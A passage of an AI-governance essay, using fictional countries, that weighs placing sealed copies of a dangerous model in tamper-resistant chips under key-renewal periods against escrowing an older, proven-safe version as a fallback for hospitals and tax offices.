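A project could also place a sealed copy of the model in Southland, inside chips designed to hide the weights, and let it run for 90 days at a time. Each renewal would require keys from six founders. If they refused, Southland would have up to 90 days' warning, and Westland couldn't shorten it by breaking a promise. Ninety days would be just enough to revive a fallback like Northland's old payment system. But the founders couldn't stop Southland from misusing the copy before the period ended. A shorter period would let them stop misuse sooner, but it would also make coercion quicker. Thieves might also defeat the chips' protections, as researchers did with protected processors in the TEE.fail attack.

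Giving Southland an older model is safer. The project could release a version to escrow only after, say, two years of use without serious harm, and let Southland run it whenever the main service stopped. Hospitals and tax offices would then still have a working model if the newest one were shut down, and the project wouldn't have to give more people access to the dangerous model. Southland would still need its own chips and trained staff, and the old model might be too weak for cyber defence. The project would also have to make sure that a version that seemed safe two years earlier was still safe, because people keep finding new ways to misuse old models.
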